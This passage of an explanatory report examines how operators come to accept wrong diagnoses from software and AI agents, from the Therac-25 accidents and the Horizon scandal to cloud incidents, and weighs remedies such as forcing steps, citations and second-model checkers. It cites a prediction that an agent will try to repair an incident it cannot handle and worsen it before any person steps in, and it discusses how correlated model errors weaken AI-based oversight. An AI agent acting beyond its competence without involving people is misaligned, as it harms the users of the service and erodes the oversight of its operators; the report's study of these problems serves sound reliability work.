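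AECL redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the new version was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. Hospitals had been checking the turntable by eye since the accident. After the redesign, AECL told them they could return to normal procedures, which ended a precaution that would have been useful whatever the cause was. The Hamilton clinic's consultant and Canada's radiation regulator both recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one then.

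The claim of greater safety soon affected another investigation, in which a hospital took the repair as evidence against the correct explanation, a machine malfunction. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. Staff considered chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the damage, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later explained that, with such an improvement in safety, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

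In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose reading that was far too low. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient had in fact received a massive overdose, and he died five months later. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message and suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found no such problem. The injury was still unexplained, but the hospital concluded that the machine was working properly and put it back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same kind of quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

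Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced the message and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. If she was quick enough, the software could set the beam for the original entry and the turntable for the corrected one. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster.

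The last accident happened in Yakima in January 1987 and involved a different software fault. The program added one to a counter each time it ran a set-up routine, and skipped the check of the turntable's position whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the command to prepare for treatment at that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April.

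Ordinary testing would probably have missed this fault. If the timing of the command is random, each trial has a 1 in 256 chance of revealing it. An engineer who ran 100 trials would see no failure about 68% of the time, since (255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68. The engineer would need about 765 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

An FDA official thought the fault behind the last Yakima accident had probably also caused the Hamilton overdose 18 months earlier. If so, the new switches had not solved the problem. Leveson and Turner also consider a software error more likely than a failed switch at Hamilton, but nobody could identify the error. The link between the two accidents is therefore only probable, whereas the two Tyler accidents certainly had the same cause.

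AECL also acted too late to stop the last accident. According to an AECL quality assurance manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented it, but nine months later AECL had not installed them. Nobody knew about the counter when AECL planned these changes, but an independent safeguard can stop a dangerous result even when nobody has found the fault that causes it.

### The shortfalls that Horizon reported

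The Therac-25's operators also believed a false reading. The overdoses overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so it reported a low dose. The British Post Office accepted false readings for years from Horizon, the computer system that kept its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated it as real and often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of theft.

*Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, which covers compensation and the scandal's effects on people. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, says harm came from "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's dependability. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction'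 on faulty Horizon system*. Boad (2025), in *'Wholly unacceptable' behaviour from Post Office and Fujitsu allowed Horizon IT Scandal*, reports that false shortfalls affected around 10,000 people and that the wrongful prosecutions took place between 2000 and 2013.

Treating a false shortfall as theft could close the case without correcting the software. If a sub-postmaster paid the missing sum, the accounts balanced again. If a court convicted the sub-postmaster, the conviction seemed to support the Post Office's explanation. But a conviction based on Horizon's data was not independent evidence that the data was right. The fault could then produce another shortfall, and earlier convictions would make theft seem more likely.

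Horizon supplied only a figure, and people concluded that someone had stolen the money. An AI agent usually supplies the explanation too, which leaves the operator less to work out. The inquiry's findings also go well beyond automation bias. The Post Office Project, which comments on the inquiry, quotes Williams's finding that a number of employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the early version of Horizon could make errors. City AM reports his conclusion that managers at the Post Office and at Fujitsu, its technology supplier, "maintained a fiction" that the data was accurate. An operator who follows a wrong AI diagnosis usually has no such knowledge.

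### Quick fixes that leave the cause in place

Some faults return for years because each failure is easy to put right. The University of Chicago had a Therac-20, an older machine with the same editing fault that caused the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler. Separate circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. But ever since the university acquired the machine, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. According to Leveson and Turner, the physicist there, Frank Borger, traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing only after hearing about the Therac-25.

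Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, measured how often people fix such a problem without pursuing its cause. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. They classed 28 as errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were problems, where something a nurse needed was missing or something else got in the way. On average, a nurse met a problem about every 86 minutes.

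The researchers call it first-order problem solving when a nurse does what is necessary to continue caring for the patient and leaves the cause alone. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. This solved her problem but could have left the other unit short, and the people who supply linen did not learn of the shortage. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also addresses the cause. When a colleague from intensive care left a specialised bed on the wrong ward, one nurse returned it and also phoned the colleague's manager to prevent a repeat.

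Nurses used only the first-order response for 93% of problems. The other 7% includes any attempt to draw attention to a problem, even if nothing changed. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarises related work by Tucker, reports only one instance in which the hospital changed its system to prevent a repeat.

The nurses worked around obstacles because they had patients waiting, and most of those who discussed it in interviews found it gratifying. But Tucker and Edmondson estimate that nurses lost 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift to failures that their hospitals could have prevented. The researchers mostly chose hospitals known for excellent nursing, so the sample was not one of badly run hospitals, though it may not represent hospitals in general.

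This study covers problems whose causes nobody pursued, so it is not evidence about wrong diagnoses. The problems were seldom technically difficult. A nurse who finds an empty linen cupboard, for example, knows what is missing. An on-call engineer who restarts a service every few days without investigating similarly leaves the cause unpursued. If an agent restarted the service automatically, the pattern could be harder to notice because nobody would be inconvenienced, though a log would make the restarts easy to count.

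### How often cloud incidents repeat

Cloud providers have many incidents that resemble earlier ones, but studies define a repeat in different ways.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, examined 653 incidents from a year of Microsoft's email delivery service. Experienced engineers had assigned each one to a root cause category. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) instead used a relevance score to compare new incidents with past ones. Saha and Hoi took more than 2,000 incidents at Salesforce and measured how many words the recorded symptom, cause and resolution of each shared with those of any earlier incident.

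| Study | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the category of root cause was new | New in 163 of 653 incidents (25%); the other 490 (75%) belonged to a known category |
| *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* | Relevance of the closest past incident, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.8 for 18.8% of incidents; below 0.2 for 10.7% |
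| Saha and Hoi | Words shared with a past incident | Repeats continued throughout the period and took about as long to resolve as other incidents |

Repeats are either normal or fairly unusual, depending on how they are defined. The broad categories explain some of the difference. One of Microsoft's categories, bugs in the code, covers 15 incidents in the data, which could be 15 separate bugs or one bug that nobody fixed. Another category, with 11 incidents in 15 days, covers customers who entered an invalid setting. Engineers could have diagnosed every one of those incidents correctly without preventing the next.

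Chen and colleagues also found that 93.8% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. They suggest several reasons, including causes left unresolved after the first response, weaknesses in the system and dependence on other services that often fail. They do not say how much each contributes. The 93.8% figure may also be too high, since a single year of data captures few faults that return after eight or ten months.

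The finding from Salesforce is more surprising, because a team that has already solved a problem should solve it faster the next time. Saha and Hoi attribute the lack of improvement mainly to how hard it was to reuse old investigations, which were long and unstructured. Another possible explanation is that some of the recorded causes were wrong.

None of these studies can show how many repeats came from wrong diagnoses, because they rely at least partly on what people recorded. Suppose engineers record the booking service's first slowdown as a bad query and its second as a memory leak, when the same fault caused both. A comparison of recorded causes would miss the repeat. If the engineers had blamed a query both times, the comparison would find the repeat but give the wrong cause. A company would have to reinvestigate both incidents to find out whether the recorded causes were right.

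### Recurrences after an agent's diagnosis

It is unclear whether any company has published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an operator accepted an agent's wrong diagnosis and the same fault then caused another failure. Two accounts discussed earlier come close. Claude repeatedly mistook a lost cache for a shortage of servers, but Palcuie recognized the mistake and corrected it. At Kiro, an outdated line in a document misled the agent on several tickets before anyone noticed, but Somarouthu does not say whether any failure returned as a result.

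Reed describes one of several incidents that other engineers shared with him. A company was running two versions of a service, one in Java and one in Go, and the Go version left some data without the necessary labels. The team asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code into Go, and the new code caused another incident and days of extra cleanup. Nobody had asked the AI for tests, and the engineers reviewing the code knew little Go, which was why they had used AI. Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times as long, but he concedes that he cannot prove it. The team seems to have diagnosed the original problem correctly, but it accepted a faulty repair.

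In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein replies to Tane's proposal that agents should be the first to respond to every alarm. He agrees that they will often succeed, but predicts that an agent will eventually face an incident it cannot handle, try to repair it anyway and make it worse before any person gets involved. People would notice that failure, but a wrong repair that seems to work would attract much less attention.

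Failures could recur fairly often after an agent diagnoses them and still leave little public trace. A wrong diagnosis of the first failure looks like a success, so the mistake is found only if someone investigates the second failure thoroughly. By then, the company may have deleted the telemetry from the first failure, and its records may list the wrong cause.

The records may not show that an agent was involved either. In Reed's example, the person coordinating the response did not know that the team was using AI. Reed believes that the coordinator would probably have found someone who understood Go if they had known. An engineer can also paste an agent's mistaken diagnosis into a ticket under their own name, and a later reader would take it for a human mistake.

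A company may know the cause of a failure and not publish it. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of data on service failures, found a stated cause in only 2.1% of the events that Amazon's cloud business reported. Microsoft's and Google's cloud reports gave no root cause for about 46% of outages. A report that gives a cause may still leave out an earlier wrong diagnosis.

Medical devices had a similar problem in the 1980s, even though a regulator oversaw them. American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the FDA did not learn of the Therac-25 overdose in Marietta until after the Tyler accidents the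 following year. Other hospitals with the machine heard about the accidents mostly from one another.

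## What gets operators to investigate

Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, found the Therac-25's editing fault by taking the machine out of service and testing it until the error message came back. Companies cannot do that after every alarm, but they can make checking easier and re-examine some of the diagnoses that nobody checked at the time. Most evidence on such measures comes from experiments with students, clinicians and paid online participants, not from live operations with AI agents. Several popular measures did badly in these experiments.

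### Practice before an incident

In the AutoCAMS simulation, students who had seen the decision aid give one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) propose that companies use this effect by deliberately programming errors into decision aids and pointing out any that people miss.

A team can replay an old incident from stored telemetry and give the engineer a wrong summary, which would be reckless in a live incident. Wrong summaries that the agent actually produced are probably best, since errors invented by a trainer may be easier to spot. Some replays should have correct summaries, because engineers who see only wrong ones may learn to reject diagnoses. The team will notice this only if it counts rejected correct diagnoses as well as accepted wrong ones. Missed alarms are no substitute for wrong diagnoses in training,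 because the Berlin students who experienced them did not check diagnoses any more thoroughly.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) lists exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success, along with training about automation bias and prompts to verify. The Berlin result is more encouraging, but it is based on eleven errors and a single session, so a team would have to guess how often to repeat the training.

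Simulated incidents are meant instead to preserve engineers' ability to diagnose faults. InfoQ recommends game days, in which a team rehearses its response to a planned failure, and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how it copes. The recommendation comes from a discussion hosted by a company that sells simulations, and it includes no measurements. A two-hour exercise for six engineers takes as much time as 36 checks of 20 minutes each. A team could test whether the exercises are worth the time by having engineers diagnose replayed faults without the agent before and after a few months of exercises. Planners also tend to choose faults they already understand, so the exercises may be poor preparation for the incidents that agents get wrong.

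### Warnings and assigned responsibility

The easiest remedy is to tell operators that the agent makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues tested both with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles. Another screen showed transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personality.

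One group received basic instructions. Another group also read that similar systems make errors and that its members must check the ratings. The last group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to explain it.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
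|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chat transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Clicks in chat transcripts, second job | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Good applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Good applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased checking in the first three rows, but most other measures of checking did not change. It did not significantly improve participants' choices. For the second job, warned participants put the extra effort into the chat transcripts, where they could not see the dashboard's errors. Yet warned participants rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group rated theirs. Assigning responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

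The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since every group chose more than four of the five good applicants. People who checked the profiles more chose better, but they may also have been more careful in general. Kupfer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. A team could therefore ask operators which readings they compared with the diagnosis, instead of reminding them that they are accountable for the outcome.

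In the prescribing study, Lyell and colleagues told 120 senior medical students that the software's alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should "always double check" against a drug reference built into the program. The students still made many errors. When the software warned against a safe medicine, they withheld it in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when they had no software. When it failed to flag a dangerous prescription, they missed the danger 78% of the time, compared with 49% without software and 8% when the software flagged it correctly. Every student received the same instruction, so the study does not measure whether the instruction reduced errors.

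The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that compared remedies more directly. Four hundred people solved problems with a language model that either displayed a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, or implied its answer without stating it. Each method reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions, but in general none helped people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision. An operator who becomes warier of everything the agent writes will reject more correct diagnoses as well as more wrong ones.

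### Evidence that is quick to check

The design of the summary may matter more than the accompanying instructions. The nurse study is a reason to put the evidence above the diagnosis, or even to leave the diagnosis out. But leaving out information does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial AI solution than when they saw no explanation, and complete solutions worked better still. A team that hides the diagnosis also loses some of the time the agent saves.

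The effort a check takes seems to matter. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people deciding whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, much like the checking rule. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. A link to the query behind a claim can make verification easy enough if it opens the right graph for the right hour, but a link to a dashboard with forty graphs probably does not.

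People use such links more than the figures for web search suggest, at least in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who saw citations opened at least one. Those who checked more also trusted the answers less. They may have checked because they were suspicious, or they may have been disappointed by what they found. The review of AI advisors describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones.

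A summary can lose its benefit if it is too long. Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, quotes Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, who finds that evaluating an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a colleague's short remark. She adds that people know which colleagues are usually right. Somarouthu says the Kiro agent at first posted all its working in threads that customers could see. It now posts one short message and puts the details in a separate log.

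Links lead only to evidence the agent chose, and better design cannot change that. In Palcuie's cache failure, every link in a summary that blamed a surge in demand could have opened a real graph of rising load.

### Writing down a hypothesis first

Operators need their own idea of what caused an incident to look for evidence the agent did not choose. One way to prompt this is to require them to write down a likely cause before reading the agent's diagnosis. Researchers call this kind of required step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think about the problem.

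Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such steps with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for it. Results did not differ significantly between the three forcing steps, so the table combines them.

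| Identifying the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, forcing steps recovered almost half of the accuracy people had lost by using the AI, but people with no AI still did much better. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The AI was right on about three-quarters of the meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing steps reduce reliance on correct predictions. The trade-off can still be worthwhile for incidents in which accepting a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than doubting a right one.

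Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although these differences were not significant. Across all designs, people who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the steps in giving the complete answer, which included choosing a replacement. When the AI was wrong, however, both groups improved similarly at identifying the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

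Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

A trial with doctors also found no overall benefit from answering first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to discuss them. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on average, and those who first wrote their own assessment scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by about nine points. But the AI working alone scored at least as high as either group, so a clinician who deferred to it usually gained. The trial is therefore weak evidence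 about whether answering first protects against wrong advice, which is the purpose of the step. Answering first added only about a minute per case.

During an incident, the step is easiest to fit in while the agent is still investigating. Kiro's agent typically takes more than 13 minutes, which is long enough for an engineer who is already awake to write one line. If the pager goes off only when the diagnosis is ready, the engineer could take a reversible action first, then write the line before reading further.

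### Naming what would disprove the diagnosis

A summary can also include an observation that would show its diagnosis to be wrong. For a supposed surge in demand, it might say, "New customer requests should have risen with the load. If they stayed level, this diagnosis is wrong." The operator then has one graph to open and knows what to look for. The observation has to distinguish the diagnosis from other likely causes. "Errors rose during the incident" would fit almost any cause, and an agent already committed to one explanation may choose a test that explanation is sure to pass.

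No experiment seems to have tested such a line in an incident summary. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks. Three of the five contained a deliberate error. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

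People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than people who considered changes but not significantly fewer than people who had no extra step. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, identifying assumptions more than halved the odds of a correct verdict compared with no extra step. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions step, but their two analyses conflict, so the experiment gives a team little reason to adopt it.

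Participants rated the combination of both steps the most helpful, although it was not the most effective. Long suggests piloting an AI tool and asking engineers what they think of it. Their opinions are a good guide to whether the tool is annoying, but a poor one to whether it helps them catch errors. In the same session, her colleague John Allspaw cited a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved since, but people may be no better at judging their effects.

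### Keeping suspected causes apart from confirmed ones

During an outage, an operator may reasonably act on a diagnosis without checking it, but the company can still keep that diagnosis from being treated as established fact. One way is to have Claude leave to-dos in draft reviews, as it does at Anthropic. Palcuie says that Claude is much better at summarising reviews for the team's future plans when it works from reviews that people have vetted. He doesn't say how many errors the to-dos catch.

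Since Claude does not notice all its doubts, a template could also include fields that the agent is not allowed to fill in, such as who compared the diagnosis with the telemetry and what they found. Another field could record what the timeline omits. Allspaw points out that every timeline reflects its author's opinion of what matters, and asks which events an AI dismisses when it builds one. The obvious risk is that a tired engineer types "checked" in every field.

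Ticket statuses can record the same distinction. Many systems mark an incident only as open or closed, so when a restart clears the alarm, the incident is closed even if nobody has found the cause. Liu and Chen, whose trading system could not explain its losses, separate four levels of evidence. The table applies them to the booking service with the memory leak.

| Level of evidence | In the booking service | Status of the ticket |
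|---|---|---|
| An observed outcome | Responses are fast again | Mitigated |
| A symptom measured against a stated reference | Response times match those of the same evening last week | Mitigated |
| A link to one part of the system | Memory use in one program rose along with the delays | Cause suspected |
| A cause | A test copy fills its memory under the same load, and stops when engineers remove the faulty code | Cause confirmed |

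The last level takes hours of work, which many incidents don't justify. "Mitigated, cause unknown" has to be an acceptable final status, or engineers with a target for closed tickets will mark causes as confirmed just to close the tickets.

Records should also separate what an AI proposed from what someone did. In the trading system, an AI reviewer recommended changing a setting that had no effect in the mode the system was using. A note two days later recorded that nobody had made the change. Without that note, someone could later have credited the proposal with the system's recovery.

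Under a reopening rule, a repeat incident prompts a recheck of the earlier diagnosis. When an alarm fires with the same symptoms as a recent incident, the software reopens the earlier ticket, changes its cause from confirmed to suspected, and assigns both incidents to one person. A 30-day window would catch most repeats like those in Microsoft's email service. It would miss repeats that happen later and faults that return with different symptoms. It would also reopen some tickets because of a coincidence, but checking these takes little work if the person only has to compare two sets of readings.

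Teams can then use the status to decide what enters an agent's memory. Under a rule stricter than Kiro's format checks, the memory would include the actions and telemetry from every incident, but a diagnosis would be added as guidance only when its cause is confirmed. The agent would learn more slowly, and it would have little guidance if the team confirmed few causes.

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS07-BP02 Establish operational knowledge management systems* recommends auditing such a knowledge base every quarter and retiring outdated entries. It also advises teams to add each new kind of failure to the knowledge base in the week they diagnose it. An agent that completes 250 investigations a month, as Kiro's does, could add 750 entries between audits. The quarterly audit is useful for removing advice about systems that have changed, but it is too slow to be the main defence against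 wrong diagnoses.

### A second AI as checker

Reviewing all these diagnoses takes time, so companies may prefer to give the job to another AI. At Kiro, when the agent identifies a question as ambiguous, it sends it to models from three providers at once and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Somarouthu does not report how often they disagree or how often this exposes an error. The check also depends on the agent recognising ambiguity, so it would not run when the agent is confident in a wrong answer.

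Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, but also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

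A second model catches fewer of an agent's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each is wrong about 20 of 100 incidents. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will be wrong about only 4 of the agent's 20 errors, and with three possible wrong answers it will repeat the agent's answer in one or two. If the team investigates the disagreements and accepts the rest, about 2% of the diagnoses it accepts will be wrong. Now suppose that the second model is wrong about 12 of the 20 and repeats the agent's answer in 60% of those. The team then misses about seven errors, and 9% of the diagnoses it accepts are wrong. The second model still helps, since that is less than half of the original 20%, but a team that assumed the errors were unrelated would greatly overestimate its protection.

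Shared training data is one likely reason that different AI models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping internet data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Some of that correlation would arise between any competent forecasters, because an unexpected event makes them all wrong in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge but could not determine which of several causes was responsible.

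Misleading evidence could affect incident diagnoses the way an unexpected event affects forecasts. If three models receive Palcuie's graph, which does not show the cache, they may well all blame a surge in demand. A checker with access to other telemetry would probably add more than one from another company that sees the same graph.

The checker should also reach its own conclusion before it sees the agent's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. Withholding the first diagnosis is therefore safer than telling a model to ignore it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on research on people to test whether language models that look for security flaws rely too much on another program's assurances. One remedy it tries is making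 the model commit to a judgement first.

Using a checker weaker than the agent is also a problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks down models more accurate than itself, because it cannot recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Checks written as ordinary software do not share a language model's blind spots, but they cannot judge whether the diagnosed cause is right. Kiro's team added such checks for arithmetic, alarm states and duplicate tickets, which removed whole categories of errors that people had previously caught in review.

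### Which of ten incidents to investigate

Suppose a team has ten incidents in a week, and its on-call engineers have accepted the agent's diagnosis of each. A full human investigation takes 90 minutes and catches 80% of wrong diagnoses. The team can spare six hours, enough for four investigations.

For each incident, the team estimates the chance that the diagnosis is wrong and the loss if nobody corrects it. The loss includes recurrences and harm to customers, which the team converts into minutes of work. Under the checking rule, the average saving is the chance of an error × 0.8 × the loss. All the figures are invented.

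| Incident | Chance the diagnosis is wrong | Loss if it stays wrong (minutes) | Average saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data-copying service lost records; nothing similar in the archive | 50% | 1,000 | 400 |
| Checkout failed for 40 minutes; agent blames a release | 10% | 3,000 | 240 |
| Search slowed down for the third time this month; a restart cleared it again | 50% | 600 | 240 |
| Log-in delays | 10% | 400 | 32 |
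| Supplier outage, confirmed by the supplier | 5% | 200 | 8 |
| Nightly report late | 10% | 100 | 8 |
| Expired certificate on an internal site | 2% | 300 | 5 |
| Full disk on a logging server | 5% | 120 | 5 |
| Failed software build | 5% | 60 | 2 |
| Badly set alarm | 10% | 30 | 2 |

The data-copying failure is worth investigating because it is new, the checkout failure because the stakes are high, and the search slowdown because it keeps coming back. Together these three investigations take 270 minutes and save 880 minutes on average. Investigating all ten would take 900 minutes and save about 942, a net gain of only about 42 minutes.

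The team chooses the fourth incident at random from the other seven. Investigating it takes 90 minutes and saves about 9 on average, a net loss of 81 minutes a week, but it shows the team how often the agent is wrong about incidents that look routine. It is also the team's only chance of catching a fault such as the lost cache, which seems familiar and would get a low score in the table. A program should make the choice, not the engineers. The investigator should write down a conclusion before seeing the agent's, and must start before the company deletes the telemetry.

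A team that investigates one random routine incident a week will take a long time to estimate how often the summaries are wrong. If it finds no errors in ten weeks, the true error rate among routine incidents could still be as high as 26%, even if its investigations catch every error. Suppose the team finds three errors in 50 weekly investigations, or 6%. Since an investigation catches only 80% of errors, the best estimate of the true rate is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 21%.

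The team should not pool these results with the others, because that would overstate the error rate. Suppose it also found 44 errors in the 150 incidents it chose deliberately. Pooling all 200 investigations and correcting for missed errors would give an error rate of about 29%. But the 150 were the most doubtful incidents of the year, while the 50 represent 350 routine ones. Weighting each group by the number of incidents it represents gives an estimate of 55 wrong diagnoses among the 150 and 26 among the 350, or 16% of all 500.

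The random investigations can also change the following year's choices. If operators found from them that the agent was wrong about 30% of routine incidents, investigating the log-in delays would save 96 minutes on average instead of 32, so it would be worth the 90 minutes it takes.
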